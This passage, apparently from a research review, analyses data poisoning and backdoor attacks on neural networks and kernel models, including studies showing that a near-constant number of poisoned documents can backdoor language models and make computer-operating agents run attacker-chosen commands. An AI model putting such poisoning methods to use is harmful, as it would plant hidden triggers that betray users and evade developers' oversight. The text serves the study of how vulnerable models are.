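Later that year, *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) reported availability attacks, rather than targeted ones, on networks in which every layer was trainable. The method traced the training run backwards to calculate how a poison point had affected the final weights.

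They first compared two linear classifiers with a network of ten hidden neurons, using 100 training examples. On a set of emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the linear classifiers' error to as much as 30% and the network's to 25%. On a set of ransomware and harmless programs, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

The claim that deep networks are more resilient comes from a smaller experiment with handwritten digits. Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poison points to 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 and trained a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights. Over five random splits of the data, the error rose only slightly, and not significantly. In the same setting, poison raised the error of logistic regression, a linear classifier, from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seemed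 more resilient when a very small fraction of the training data was poisoned, but they called the experiments preliminary and said a systematic analysis was still needed.

This is weak evidence about fixed features. The logistic regression worked directly on pixels, so it differed from the network both in its features and in whether they could change. Logistic regression on the network's own frozen features would have been a better comparison. The attack on the network may also have failed because of the optimiser. The poisons made for the convolutional network looked identical to the original digits, whereas those made for logistic regression were visibly altered. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that the shape of the network's decision function may explain the difference, but the images would also be nearly unchanged if the optimiser received poor gradients and hardly moved from its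 starting point.

### One poison or fifty

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest contrast between training with frozen features and training the full network. It uses a feature collision, in which the attacker slightly alters an ordinary image until its features almost match the target's. For example, a poisoned image of a frog still looks like a frog to a human labeller but has nearly the same features as an image of a particular aeroplane.

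The experiment on the frozen case used the same network and dog-versus-fish task as Koh and Liang. Each of 1,099 test images was attacked separately by adding one poisoned image to the training set and retraining the last layer. Every attack succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%, while accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The poison rotated the boundary between the two classes by an average of 23 degrees.

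Shafahi and colleagues then attacked a small version of AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They started from trained weights and updated all the layers for ten epochs, or passes through the data. The attack failed in their illustration with one poison frog. The frog's features overlapped with the target aeroplane's before retraining, but afterwards they were back among those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's remained among those of other aeroplanes.

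The attack needed about 50 poisons to succeed, each made from a different photograph with the target overlaid at 30% opacity. It made the network classify birds as dogs in about 60% of 30 trials. When the attacker wanted aeroplanes classified as frogs, the success rate was 53% for randomly chosen targets and 70% for the 50 aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. Retraining moved the target's features into the frog class along with those of the poisons, while the class boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree.

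Comparing one poison with fifty exaggerates the difference. The frozen model had 1,801 training examples including the poison, so one poison was about 0.06% of the data. Fifty poisons are about 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. That fraction is less than twice as large, though the CIFAR-10 attack also had a lower success rate. The two experiments also used different networks, image sizes and numbers of classes, so they can't show how much of the difference came from freezing the layers.

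The result with the frozen extractor also depended on the small training set. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. They warn that an attacker can't generally expect 100% success against a frozen extractor. When they added 900 pictures of cats as a third class, bringing the training set to 2,700 images, the attack still succeeded on all 100 targets they tried. But the third class also raised the number of trainable weights to 6,144, so the model still had more weights than examples.

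### Whether the features have to change

Shafahi and colleagues explain the failure of the single poison by saying that retraining corrected flaws in the early layers. This sounds like feature learning, but a kernel model that includes the gradients of every layer could resist the same poison with its features fixed. For the network with one hidden layer described earlier, the NTK is

$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_j\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x')+(x\cdot x')\,\frac1n\sum_j a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x').$$

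The first sum comes from the last layer's weights and is the kernel of the frozen model. The remaining term comes from the first layer's weights and depends directly on the pixels through $x\cdot x'$. A feature collision makes the poison and the target identical in the first sum, but their pixels still differ, so they are different inputs to the full NTK, which can assign them different labels.

A small example shows how far this goes. Suppose that the clean model predicts $-1$ for the target and for all the poisons, which have the label $+1$. After removing everything that the clean data determine, let the target's features be a vector of length 1. Let each poison's features consist of that same vector plus a private part of length 2 at a right angle to it. The private part stands for the differences that only the earlier layers detect. If the $m$ poisons come from different photographs,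 let their private parts also be at right angles to one another. The one-point formula extends to several points by replacing the division with a matrix inverse, and the prediction at the target rises by

$$\frac{2m}{m+4}.$$

If all the poisons come from the same photograph and share its private part, they act as a single point, and the rise is $2/(1+4)=0.4$ regardless of how many there are. The frozen model has no private part, so one poison is enough.

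| Number of poisons | Frozen extractor | All layers, same photograph | All layers, different photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 | +1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 10 | +1 | −0.6 | +0.43 |
| 50 | +1 | −0.6 | +0.85 |

Shafahi and colleagues found a similar pattern. One poison failed, while many poisons made from different photographs often succeeded. In their test on one target, the attack failed when the many poisons were all made from a single photograph, and it also failed without the overlay. In the kernel example, an overlay would increase the part that the poisons share with the target, which strengthens the attack when that part is small to begin with.

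The kernel in this example never changes, so the results of *Poison Frogs* are compatible with feature learning but could also occur without it. They show that a network trained on all its weights is harder to steer than a kernel built from its last layer alone, but not that the network is harder to steer than its own full NTK, the kernel that Hayase and Oh used. Movement of the features in the last hidden layer can't settle the question, because a lazy network also changes its predictions partly through its earlier layers. Researchers would have to train the linearised network on the same poisoned images to settle it.

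### Networks trained from scratch

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) argues that the earlier attacks failed because of how the attackers designed their poisons. Feature collision requires a feature extractor that stays roughly the same after the poison enters the data, but a network trained from scratch has no such extractor at the start. The method of Muñoz-González and colleagues allowed for changes in the network, but it traced training back over 60 to 200 steps for a single network. Huang and colleagues argue that numerical errors build up over so many steps. They also found that poisons designed on one network overfitted to its weights and failed on a newly initialised one.

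They instead looked only two training steps ahead and averaged the result over 24 networks at different stages of training, which produced poisons that did not depend on one particular set of weights. They tested these poisons on CIFAR-10 with ten target images for each pair of classes, and trained six networks from different random starts for each target. With poison in 1% of the training images, the networks gave the target the attacker's label in 40% to 90% of runs, depending on the network design and the classes. For ResNet20, a 20-layer network, the rate was 72% when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. Feature collision had a 0% success rate on the same pair of classes at every budget.

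This disproves the strong form of the view, that training from scratch protects a network because it can always learn to separate the poison from the target. Huang and colleagues did not use the overlay either. When they plotted the features of a successful attack on a fine-tuned network, the poisons had not collided with the target, but retraining had still moved the target across the class boundary. The poisons worked by changing how the features developed, which an attacker who assumes a fixed feature extractor would miss.

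The result does not directly contradict the 2017 digit experiment. Both attackers controlled about 1% of the training data, but Huang and colleagues wanted to change the prediction for one image, which is much easier than raising the error on every test image.

The evidence does support a more limited claim, that an attack needs more poisons when the network is trained from scratch. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of an already trained network, they reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images. When they trained from scratch, their success was lower even with 500. However, the attacker in the fine-tuning experiment knew the victim's exact starting weights, while the attacker in the from-scratch experiment knew neither the random starting weights nor the order of the training examples. This uncertainty could explain much of the difference, even if both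 networks were equally sensitive to the best possible poison.

Poisons made on ResNet20 also succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other network designs, but those made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. A low success rate on one network may therefore be due to the network on which the attacker prepared the poison.

### Giving the attacker more information

Availability attacks on neural networks remained weak for longer. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) note that earlier poisons had only slightly reduced networks' accuracy. They compared data poisoning with gradient attacks, in which a malicious participant in shared training sends false gradients instead of data. Earlier work had proved the two equivalent for convex models, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. Training only the last layer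 on fixed features with the usual classification loss is a convex problem, but training all the layers is not, so it was possible that non-convexity protected networks from poisoned data.

Bouaziz and colleagues showed that this is not always so. They searched for images whose gradients imitate a harmful gradient, and with as little as 1% poisoned data they reduced networks on CIFAR-10 to the accuracy of random guessing. The poisons were valid images with valid labels. However, the attacker knew the network's current weights and could add new poisons at every training step. An ordinary poisoner prepares a fixed set of examples before training starts and can't respond to what the network does.

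Bouaziz and colleagues suspected that poisoning had looked weak partly because poisoners had fewer opportunities to intervene, so they gave both kinds of attacker the same opportunities. Their result shows that poisoned data can severely damage a non-convex model, but not that a data set poisoned once, before training, could do the same. A network's changing weights may still hinder that kind of attack, since a poison that has the right effect at one stage of training may have a different effect later.

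### When a frozen extractor is the harder target

Fixed features can also make an attack harder. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024), Lu, Yang and colleagues studied availability attacks on classifiers with a frozen feature extractor and a trainable last layer. In one setting, which they call fine-tuning, the extractor and the last layer were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. In the other, transfer learning, the extractor was trained on ImageNet, a larger dataset. Only the last layer was trainable in both settings, so comparing them provides no direct evidence about training a whole network.

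The table gives the loss of accuracy when the attacker added 1,500 poisons to the 50,000 training images, a budget of 3%. Clean accuracy was 89.71% in the fine-tuning setting and 93.03% in the transfer setting.

| What the attacker could add | Fine-tuning: points lost | Transfer learning: points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary feature vectors | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Arbitrary pixel values | 29.54 | 39.35 |
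| Images kept close to real ones | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Images matched to harmful features, kept close to real ones | 6.30 | 21.53 |

An attacker who could insert features directly did great damage, as expected for a model that is linear in its features. But a real attacker must supply images, and there may be no normal-looking image from which the extractor produces the required features. The harmful feature vectors were about four times larger than ordinary ones. The unrestricted images had pixel values about 100 times larger than those of clean images, so a simple data check would have caught them. A feature collision largely avoids this problem because it imitates the features of the target, which is a real photograph.

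Lu and colleagues found cases in which a fixed-feature model was harder to steer than a network trained end to end. Keeping the poisons realistic reduced the damage by 27 percentage points with a frozen extractor, compared with about 10 points at the same budget in earlier results for end-to-end training. They conclude that feasible poisons are harder to construct for a fixed extractor. They also found that a well-known method of spoiling a data set, which adds faint noise to every image, was much less effective when the extractor was frozen.

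Transfer learning was more vulnerable than the fine-tuning setting, but the cause is unclear because the transfer experiments also used different training data and a larger network, with 2,048 features instead of 512. The 21.53 points lost to the matched images may overstate what an attacker could do undetected, since about a tenth of those poisons had abnormally large pixel values.

The amount of data may explain why frozen extractors seemed so fragile in 2017 and 2018 and less so here. Koh and Liang had fewer pictures of dogs and fish than the extractor had features, so the model was free to fit a single poison. With 512 features and 50,000 images, the clean data probably constrain the model too much for that, and a poison has to outweigh many clean examples. Even 1,500 realistic poisons did little damage. A full network has enough weights to fit all 50,000 labels and may therefore be more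 vulnerable to a single poison than its own frozen extractor would be.

These experiments show more about attack design than about how well networks resist poisoning. Full training reliably defeats poisons that work only if the features stay fixed, but poisons designed for a changing network can succeed where those fail. Testing whether finite networks also resist the best attack on them would require using the same network, data and budget throughout, with separate poisons designed for the frozen extractor, the full NTK and the network itself.

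## The view that feature learning makes networks easier to backdoor

A network that trains all its layers can learn to tell a poison image from its target, and this defeated several of the attacks on single images. In a backdoor attack, the same ability can help the attacker, because the network can learn features that detect the trigger. A model with fixed features can use only the sensitivity its features already have to the trigger.

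Earlier work had linked backdoors to what a model can learn. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) identifies three factors behind a successful backdoor: the share of poisoned samples, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) treats the trigger as a feature like any other and measures its strength by how much each additional poisoned example changes the model's output. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derived formulas for how strong a trigger must be when the attacker controls a given fraction of the data. They found that the required strength grows much more slowly for a model that has learned a suitable feature.

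### Three clusters and one neuron

Seddik and Seddik study two classes of data, for example trucks with the label $+1$ and deer with the label $-1$. Both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and their means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the trucks, adds a trigger $\alpha v$ to each and relabels them as deer. The unit vector $v$ is the trigger's direction, and $\alpha$ is its strength. Trucks make up half the data, so when $\pi$ is 1%, the attacker poisons 0.5% of all training examples.

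The problem becomes simpler after whitening, which rescales the inputs so that the noise within each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let $s$ be the whitened coordinate along the line between the two class means and $t$ the coordinate along the trigger. The main results concern a hidden trigger, for which these two directions are at a right angle. A model trained on clean data then ignores the trigger entirely. The training data form three clusters:

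| Cluster | Share of the data | Mean of $s$ | Mean of $t$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trucks | $(1-\pi)/2$ | $S$ | 0 | $+1$ |
| Clean deer | $1/2$ | $-S$ | 0 | $-1$ |
| Trucks with the trigger | $\pi/2$ | $S$ | $A$ | $-1$ |

The signal strength $S$ measures how well separated the classes are. The best classifier for clean data has accuracy $\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, so $S=2$ corresponds to 97.7%. The whitened trigger strength $A$ is the distance the trigger moves an input, measured in standard deviations of the noise. It equals $\alpha T$, where $T=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$.

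The model is a single quadratic neuron,

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c .$$

The neuron's output is a linear function of the input plus $\beta$ times the square of one feature, $u\cdot x$. Training sets $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ to minimise the squared error on unlimited data. In the linear regime, which represents lazy training, $\beta$ is zero, so the neuron is a linear classifier. In the feature-learning regime, $u$ points along the whitened trigger, so $u\cdot x$ is the trigger coordinate $t$.

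### The linear model and the exponent −1/2

When $S=2$, the best linear fit on clean data is $f=0.4\,s$, which gives trucks an average prediction of 0.8. The noise in $s$ makes individual predictions vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.4. A truck with the trigger also gets 0.8 on average, because the clean model puts no weight on $t$. The poison's label is $-1$, so the average gap between label and prediction is 1.8. This gap also appears in Hayase and Oh's one-point formula.

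Least squares closes part of the gap by giving $t$ a negative weight. A linear fit depends on the data only through their means and covariances, and the poisoned cluster has the same spread as the clean ones. The trigger therefore affects the fit only by shifting the mean of that cluster. The shift has size $A$ and applies to a share $\pi/2$ of the data, so the resulting weight is proportional to $\pi A$ when the attack is weak. At test time, the trigger multiplies this weight by $A$ again. When $\pi$ is small, the prediction for a triggered truck falls by

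$$1.8\times\frac{\pi A^2/2}{1+\pi A^2/2}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is the variance of clean inputs along the trigger direction. Any weight on $t$ turns this variation into errors on clean inputs, which limits how large the weight can become. The poison has to outweigh this variation, so its effect depends on the product $\pi A^2$. To keep this product constant as $\pi$ shrinks, the attacker must increase $A$ in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$.

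An ASR of 0.9 requires 90% of triggered trucks to have a negative prediction. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the average prediction must be about $-0.51$. The fall from 0.8 is then 1.31, or 73% of the gap. The general formula for a target ASR of $a$ is

$$A_{\text{lin}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,\pi}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{S\,\big(S+\Phi^{-1}(a)\big)}{1+2S^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the share of the gap that the attack has to close. Here $\kappa=0.73$, and the required strength is about 23 when the poison fraction is 1% and about 232 when it is 0.01%. These are very strong triggers, since they move an input by 23 or 232 standard deviations of the noise.

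### The learned detector and the exponent −1/4

In the feature-learning regime, the model can also use $t^2$. For clean inputs $t^2$ averages 1, while for triggered inputs it is about $A^2$, so it separates the two much more sharply than $t$ does. The poison gives the quadratic term a weight proportional to $\pi A^2$ while the attack is weak, and the trigger then multiplies this weight by about $A^2$. The fall in the prediction becomes

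$$1.8\times\frac{\pi A^4/4}{1+\pi A^4/4}.$$

Now $\pi A^4$ has to stay constant, and the required strength is

$$A_{\text{fl}}=\left(\frac{4\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,\pi}\right)^{1/4}.$$

With a hundredth as many poisoned samples, an attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the model with the learned detector.

This law is exact only in the limit of rare poison and strong triggers. For moderate triggers, it makes the attack look somewhat too easy, because squaring $A$ plus noise also produces a noise term proportional to $A$. The predictions for triggered inputs then vary more than the law allows. Seddik and Seddik also give exact expressions for any poison fraction, which lead to these values for $S=2$ and an ASR of 0.9:

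| Poison fraction | Linear model | Learned detector, limiting law | Learned detector, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.01% | 232 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

The difference is larger when the trigger is fixed and the attacker chooses the number of poisons. With a whitened strength of 20, the attacker would have to poison about 1.3% of the trucks to backdoor the linear model but less than 0.01% to backdoor the other model.

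The poison leaves clean accuracy unchanged to first order in $\pi$ in both regimes, because it makes the model slightly worse on trucks and better on deer by the same amount. A defender who checked each class separately would see the change, but it is only about 0.14 percentage points with $S=2$ and a poison fraction of 1%.

The two regimes also share a ceiling on the ASR, although feature learning makes it easier to approach. However strong the trigger is, the model at most closes the whole gap and predicts $-1$ on average for triggered trucks, and noise along $s$ still gives a few of them a positive prediction. In the limit of rare poison, the ceiling is $\Phi(S+1/S)$, which is 99.4% for $S=2$ and never below 97.7%.

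### Experiments on synthetic data and images

Seddik and Seddik tested the formulas on synthetic Gaussian data and on three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They varied the poison fraction from 1% to 36% and searched for the trigger strength needed to reach an ASR of 0.6 or 0.9. On all four datasets, the required strength followed a power law in the poison fraction, with an exponent close to $-1/2$ for the linear model and $-1/4$ for the quadratic neuron.

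These measurements used 10,000 training points drawn from Gaussian distributions, with means and covariance estimated from each pair of image classes, rather than the images themselves. The agreement therefore confirms the mathematics for realistic covariances, but it can't show whether the laws hold for non-Gaussian data. The smallest poison fraction tested was also far above those that matter for models trained on web data.

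They also report the ASR at fixed trigger strengths. These are the results for a poison fraction of 1%, with $\alpha$ measured before whitening:

| Data | ASR at $\alpha=1$: learned / linear | ASR at $\alpha=5$: learned / linear | Clean accuracy: learned / linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8% / 8% | 70% / 33% | 93% / 93% |
| MNIST | 97% / 15% | 100% / 59% | 97% / 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95% / 7% | 99% / 25% | 97% / 94% |
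| CIFAR-10 | 53% / 33% | 99% / 42% | 71% / 66% |

The image results strongly favour the view, but the theory does not account for them. It predicts the same clean accuracy for both models, whereas on MNIST they differ by 12 percentage points. The gap in ASR is also larger than the theory predicts. If the linear model reaches 59% at $\alpha=5$, the linear formula implies a whitened strength of about 12, and so about 2.4 at $\alpha=1$. At that strength, the formula for the quadratic neuron gives an ASR below 25%, but the reported figure is 97%. The two models therefore seem to have differed in more than the quadratic term.

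Another experiment compared a neural network with frozen features to one whose features could change. Feature learning reduced the required trigger strength at every poison fraction on all four datasets. This is the most direct evidence that the effect extends beyond a single neuron. However, Seddik and Seddik do not specify the network's architecture, and freezing the features is not the same as training every layer lazily.

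Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that an attacker needs a larger trigger along directions in which the data vary more. $T$ is the trigger's size relative to the noise in its direction, so a trigger of a given size has the smallest $T$ where the data vary most. Seddik and Seddik write the reverse, and their experiments in both regimes used the direction of greatest variance, which requires the largest trigger.

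*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) supports the formula. It proves that for linear models with squared loss, the most damaging trigger lies along the direction of least variance. In its tests, triggers along the same kind of direction were the most effective against a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. Koh and Liang's alterations had also moved images in such directions.

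### Does training find the trigger?

In their main results, Seddik and Seddik assume that the feature direction is the whitened trigger rather than deriving it from training. They do so because the weight of the quadratic term is proportional to the overlap between $u$ and the trigger, so a feature at a right angle to the trigger can't detect it.

They checked the assumption by training all the parameters, including $u$, with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They used $S=1.5$ and a poison fraction of 10%. The overlap between the learned direction and the trigger was 95% of its maximum when $A=4$ and fell to 64% when $A=16$, but the ASR was still within 0.03 of the best that any direction could achieve.

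A partial overlap is often enough for the quadratic detector to matter more than the linear shift. Seddik and Seddik estimate that this happens once the overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum, where $\pi$ is the poison fraction. This threshold is about 56% for a poison fraction of 10% but only 10% for a fraction of 0.01%, so the feature can be less accurate when poison is rarer.

The runs do not show that a network would find such a feature when poison is rare. They minimised the average loss over the whole distribution, so there was no sampling noise to hide the trigger. With a finite training set, a few poisoned samples may give too weak a signal to turn the feature towards the trigger, especially in high dimensions, where a random starting direction barely overlaps with it. The neuron also had nothing else to learn, because the best fit to clean data in this model gives the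 quadratic term a weight of zero. In a real network, the poison would have to compete with features useful for the clean task.

### A linear classifier is not a full neural tangent kernel

A more basic difficulty is the choice of lazy model. Seddik and Seddik argue that a quadratic neuron with a frozen random direction behaves almost like a linear classifier in high dimensions, because its overlap with the trigger is close to zero. This is true of one neuron, but a wide network has many, and its NTK also includes the gradients with respect to their directions. For a wide layer of quadratic neurons with random directions, those gradients contribute a term proportional to

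$$(x\cdot x')^2 .$$

This kernel's features include the product of every pair of input coordinates. The square of the trigger coordinate is a combination of these products, so the fixed kernel already has the detector that Seddik and Seddik attribute to feature learning. With unlimited data, kernel regression could give this detector the necessary weight and would also follow the $-1/4$ law. The derivation of that law uses linear regression on fixed features, since $u$ stays fixed once it is set to the trigger.

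The exponent depends on the shape of the feature. For a detector that grows as $t^3$, the same calculation would keep $\pi A^6$ constant and give an exponent of $-1/6$. Fixed kernels can contain such features too, so the two laws compare a linear model with a nonlinear one, and only indirectly a lazy network with one that learns features.

Feature learning could still matter because data are limited. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so there are about 308,000 distinct products of two pixels. A kernel model has to learn a weight for each product from its training set, whereas a neuron that has found the trigger has to learn only one weight. A finite network might therefore plausibly learn a backdoor from fewer samples than its own NTK. Seddik and Seddik do not show that this happens, because they leave finite-sample training to future work.

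### Ordinary poisons and optimised ones

The attacker in this theory adds the same trigger to ordinary samples, at the same strength in training and testing. Hayase and Oh instead optimised each poison separately and found that faint perturbations worked best. Flynn and colleagues examined part of this difference by fixing the trigger's strength at test time and varying it in training. They proved that, in linear models, strengthening the trigger in training increases its influence up to a point and then reduces it.

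The formula for the linear model explains the peak. If the poison has strength $a$ in training and the trigger has strength $A$ at test time, the fraction in the formula becomes

$$\frac{\pi aA/2}{1+\pi a^2/2}.$$

The numerator grows in proportion to $a$, but the denominator eventually grows in proportion to $a^2$. The best value of $a$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 14 for a poison fraction of 1%. In the example with $S=2$, this lowers the required test-time strength only slightly, from about 23 to about 21. The exponent remains $-1/2$.

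Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in a ResNet-18. They poisoned 5% of the training data with a two-by-two-pixel trigger and averaged the results over 25 runs. Clean accuracy also rose as the training trigger became stronger, as it does in their linear theory. A network capable of feature learning therefore behaved like a linear model in several respects. They did not measure how the required trigger strength depends on the poison fraction, so the experiment does not test the two scaling laws.

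Designing poisons individually can achieve much more than a uniform change in their strength when the poisons, like Hayase and Oh's, exploit directions that the clean data do not constrain. Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited clean data, which leaves no such directions, and under that assumption a single poison has no effect. Their linear law is therefore consistent with the finding that one poison can control a kernel model, and it does not determine how many well-chosen poisons kernel ridge regression would require.

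### Poisoned documents in language models

Seddik and Seddik call their result the "theoretical counterpart" of an observation about language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor hardly changed as the models and their training sets grew. Earlier studies had expressed the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data, which implies that larger training sets need more poison.

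Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated the training with three random seeds, producing 72 models in all. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted it as successful if perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is, rose by more than 50.

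The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, about 22 times less, for the largest.

The larger models in these runs saw more clean data, so a greater sensitivity to poison could have offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also varied the data with the model fixed. They continued training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data containing a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The backdoor was similarly successful at poison rates from 0.1% to 5% once the model had seen the same number of poisoned samples. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference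 to the ASR. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the same pattern.

The theory does not predict this result. For a trigger of fixed strength, both scaling laws require a fixed fraction of poisoned samples, so the number must grow in proportion to the data. If the attacker keeps the number constant while the data grow 22-fold, the trigger must become about 4.7 times stronger under the linear law and 2.2 times stronger under the other. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger. Greater sensitivity in larger models might explain why the attack still worked in the pretraining runs, but it would not explain the Llama experiments, where the model stayed the same. It is also unlikely that the smaller models had received more poison than necessary, since 100 documents were too few even for them.

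Feature learning makes the theory less inconsistent with the observation, because a smaller increase in trigger strength compensates for the dilution. But a lazy model could also need a constant number of poisoned documents. Suppose a linear model, which learns no features, has a fixed feature that is present only when the trigger phrase appears. Clean documents never change this feature's weight, and each poisoned document closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between the weight and its target, for example 1%. The model closes 63% of the gap after 100 poisoned documents and about 92% after 250, regardless of how many clean documents it has seen. It differs from Seddik and Seddik's linear model in that clean data do not vary along the trigger and training makes a single pass without reaching the best fit.

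Some observations support this kind of explanation. Models needed more poisoned samples when many of those samples were in the same training batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. However, clean data do have some effect, because further training on them slowly weakened the backdoor. The experiments also covered only simple behaviours, and the backdoors planted in pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning.

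In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which shares authors with the earlier study, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how vulnerability changes with model size. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model that operates a computer run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of test prompts respectively, even after fine-tuning on clean data. The largest model remained somewhat vulnerable at a poison rate of 0.0005%. Because all the models were trained on the same amount of data, these results isolate the effect of model size but do not show whether the number of poisoned documents required stays constant as the data grow.

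*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a different trend for poison that shifts a model's preferences without a hidden trigger. At fixed poison rates, the effect was roughly stable across models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the smallest model retained about 40% of the effect and the largest less than 15%, so greater size does not make every kind of poison more persistent. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) deals with the loss of quality on clean data as the poison rate rises, so it does not explain why the number of documents needed for a backdoor stays constant.

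These language-model studies compare networks of different sizes, but none compares a network with a lazily trained version of itself. Comparing sizes is a poor substitute, because size does not determine whether a network trains lazily or learns features.

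## How well the neural tangent kernel predicts the training of finite networks

Comparing a network with a lazily trained version of itself requires knowing how closely the kernel describes the network. A kernel can do this well in one respect and badly in another. The NTK may stay constant while the network trains, kernel regression may make the same predictions as the trained network, and the kernel may predict how the network's output would change if someone added, altered or removed training examples. A theory of poisoning needs the last of these.

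In the kernel regime these properties come together, because the regression formula then gives the trained network's predictions for any training set, poisoned or clean. Outside that regime they separate. Write $F(K,D)$ for the prediction of kernel regression with kernel $K$ and training data $D$, and $K_D$ for the NTK of a network after it has trained on $D$. Suppose that $F(K_D,D)$ matches the trained network perfectly, whatever the data. When an attacker turns $D$ into $D'$, the network's prediction changes by

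$$\big[F(K_D,D')-F(K_D,D)\big]+\big[F(K_{D'},D')-F(K_D,D')\big].$$

The one-point formula calculates the first bracket, which is the effect of the poison on a model with a fixed kernel. It leaves out the second, which is the effect of the poison on the kernel itself. Using less poison doesn't remove the problem, because in general the two brackets shrink together. A single point in a large data set changes both the kernel and the predictions only slightly.

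### Does the kernel stay constant?

The theorems of Jacot and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues describe what happens as a network's width grows while its depth and the size of the training set stay fixed. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025) lists further requirements of a later version of the theorem: independent random starting weights, an infinitesimal learning rate, unlimited training time, squared error, ReLU activations, hidden layers of equal and sufficient width, and test inputs of length 1. Ordinary training does not meet several of these conditions. *Neural Tangent Kernels Under Stochastic Data Augmentation* (DeOliveira, Chakroborty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the theory assumes a fixed data set and gradient descent on all the data at once, whereas developers often alter images at random during training or train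 in several stages.

Depth works against width because random errors accumulate from layer to layer. As a rough model, suppose that each layer of width $n$ multiplies the kernel by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance $c/n$. After $L$ layers, the variance of the kernel relative to its squared mean is

$$\Big(1+\frac{c}{n}\Big)^{L}-1\;\approx\; e^{cL/n}-1 ,$$

which depends only on the ratio of depth to width. With $c=1$ and a width of 1,000, the relative variance is 1% for 10 layers and about 10.5% for 100. A wide network can therefore still be far from the infinite-width limit if it is also deep.

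How well the kernel predicts training also depends on the size of the starting weights. Small weights put the network in the ordered regime, where signals from different inputs become more similar from layer to layer, and large weights put it in the chaotic regime, where signals from similar inputs drift apart. At the critical boundary between the two, signals and gradients neither grow nor vanish exponentially with depth. Seleznova and Kutyniok showed in 2022 that the kernel of a fully connected network does not stay constant during training in the chaotic regime. They also showed that, in the chaotic regime and at the boundary, the ratio of depth to width governs how much the kernel varies at initialisation.

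Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, extended this work to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for image recognition. The networks had 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels per layer, with the number of channels taken as the width. They learned to tell aeroplanes from frogs in 2,048 small images from CIFAR-10. Training followed the theory as closely as possible, using squared error, gradient descent on all the data at once, and an initial output of zero. It stopped when the mean squared error fell to 0.1 or after 100,000 steps.

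Matveev and colleagues measured two quantities,

$$D_0=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\Theta_0(x,x)\big)}{\big(\operatorname{mean}\,\Theta_0(x,x)\big)^2}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
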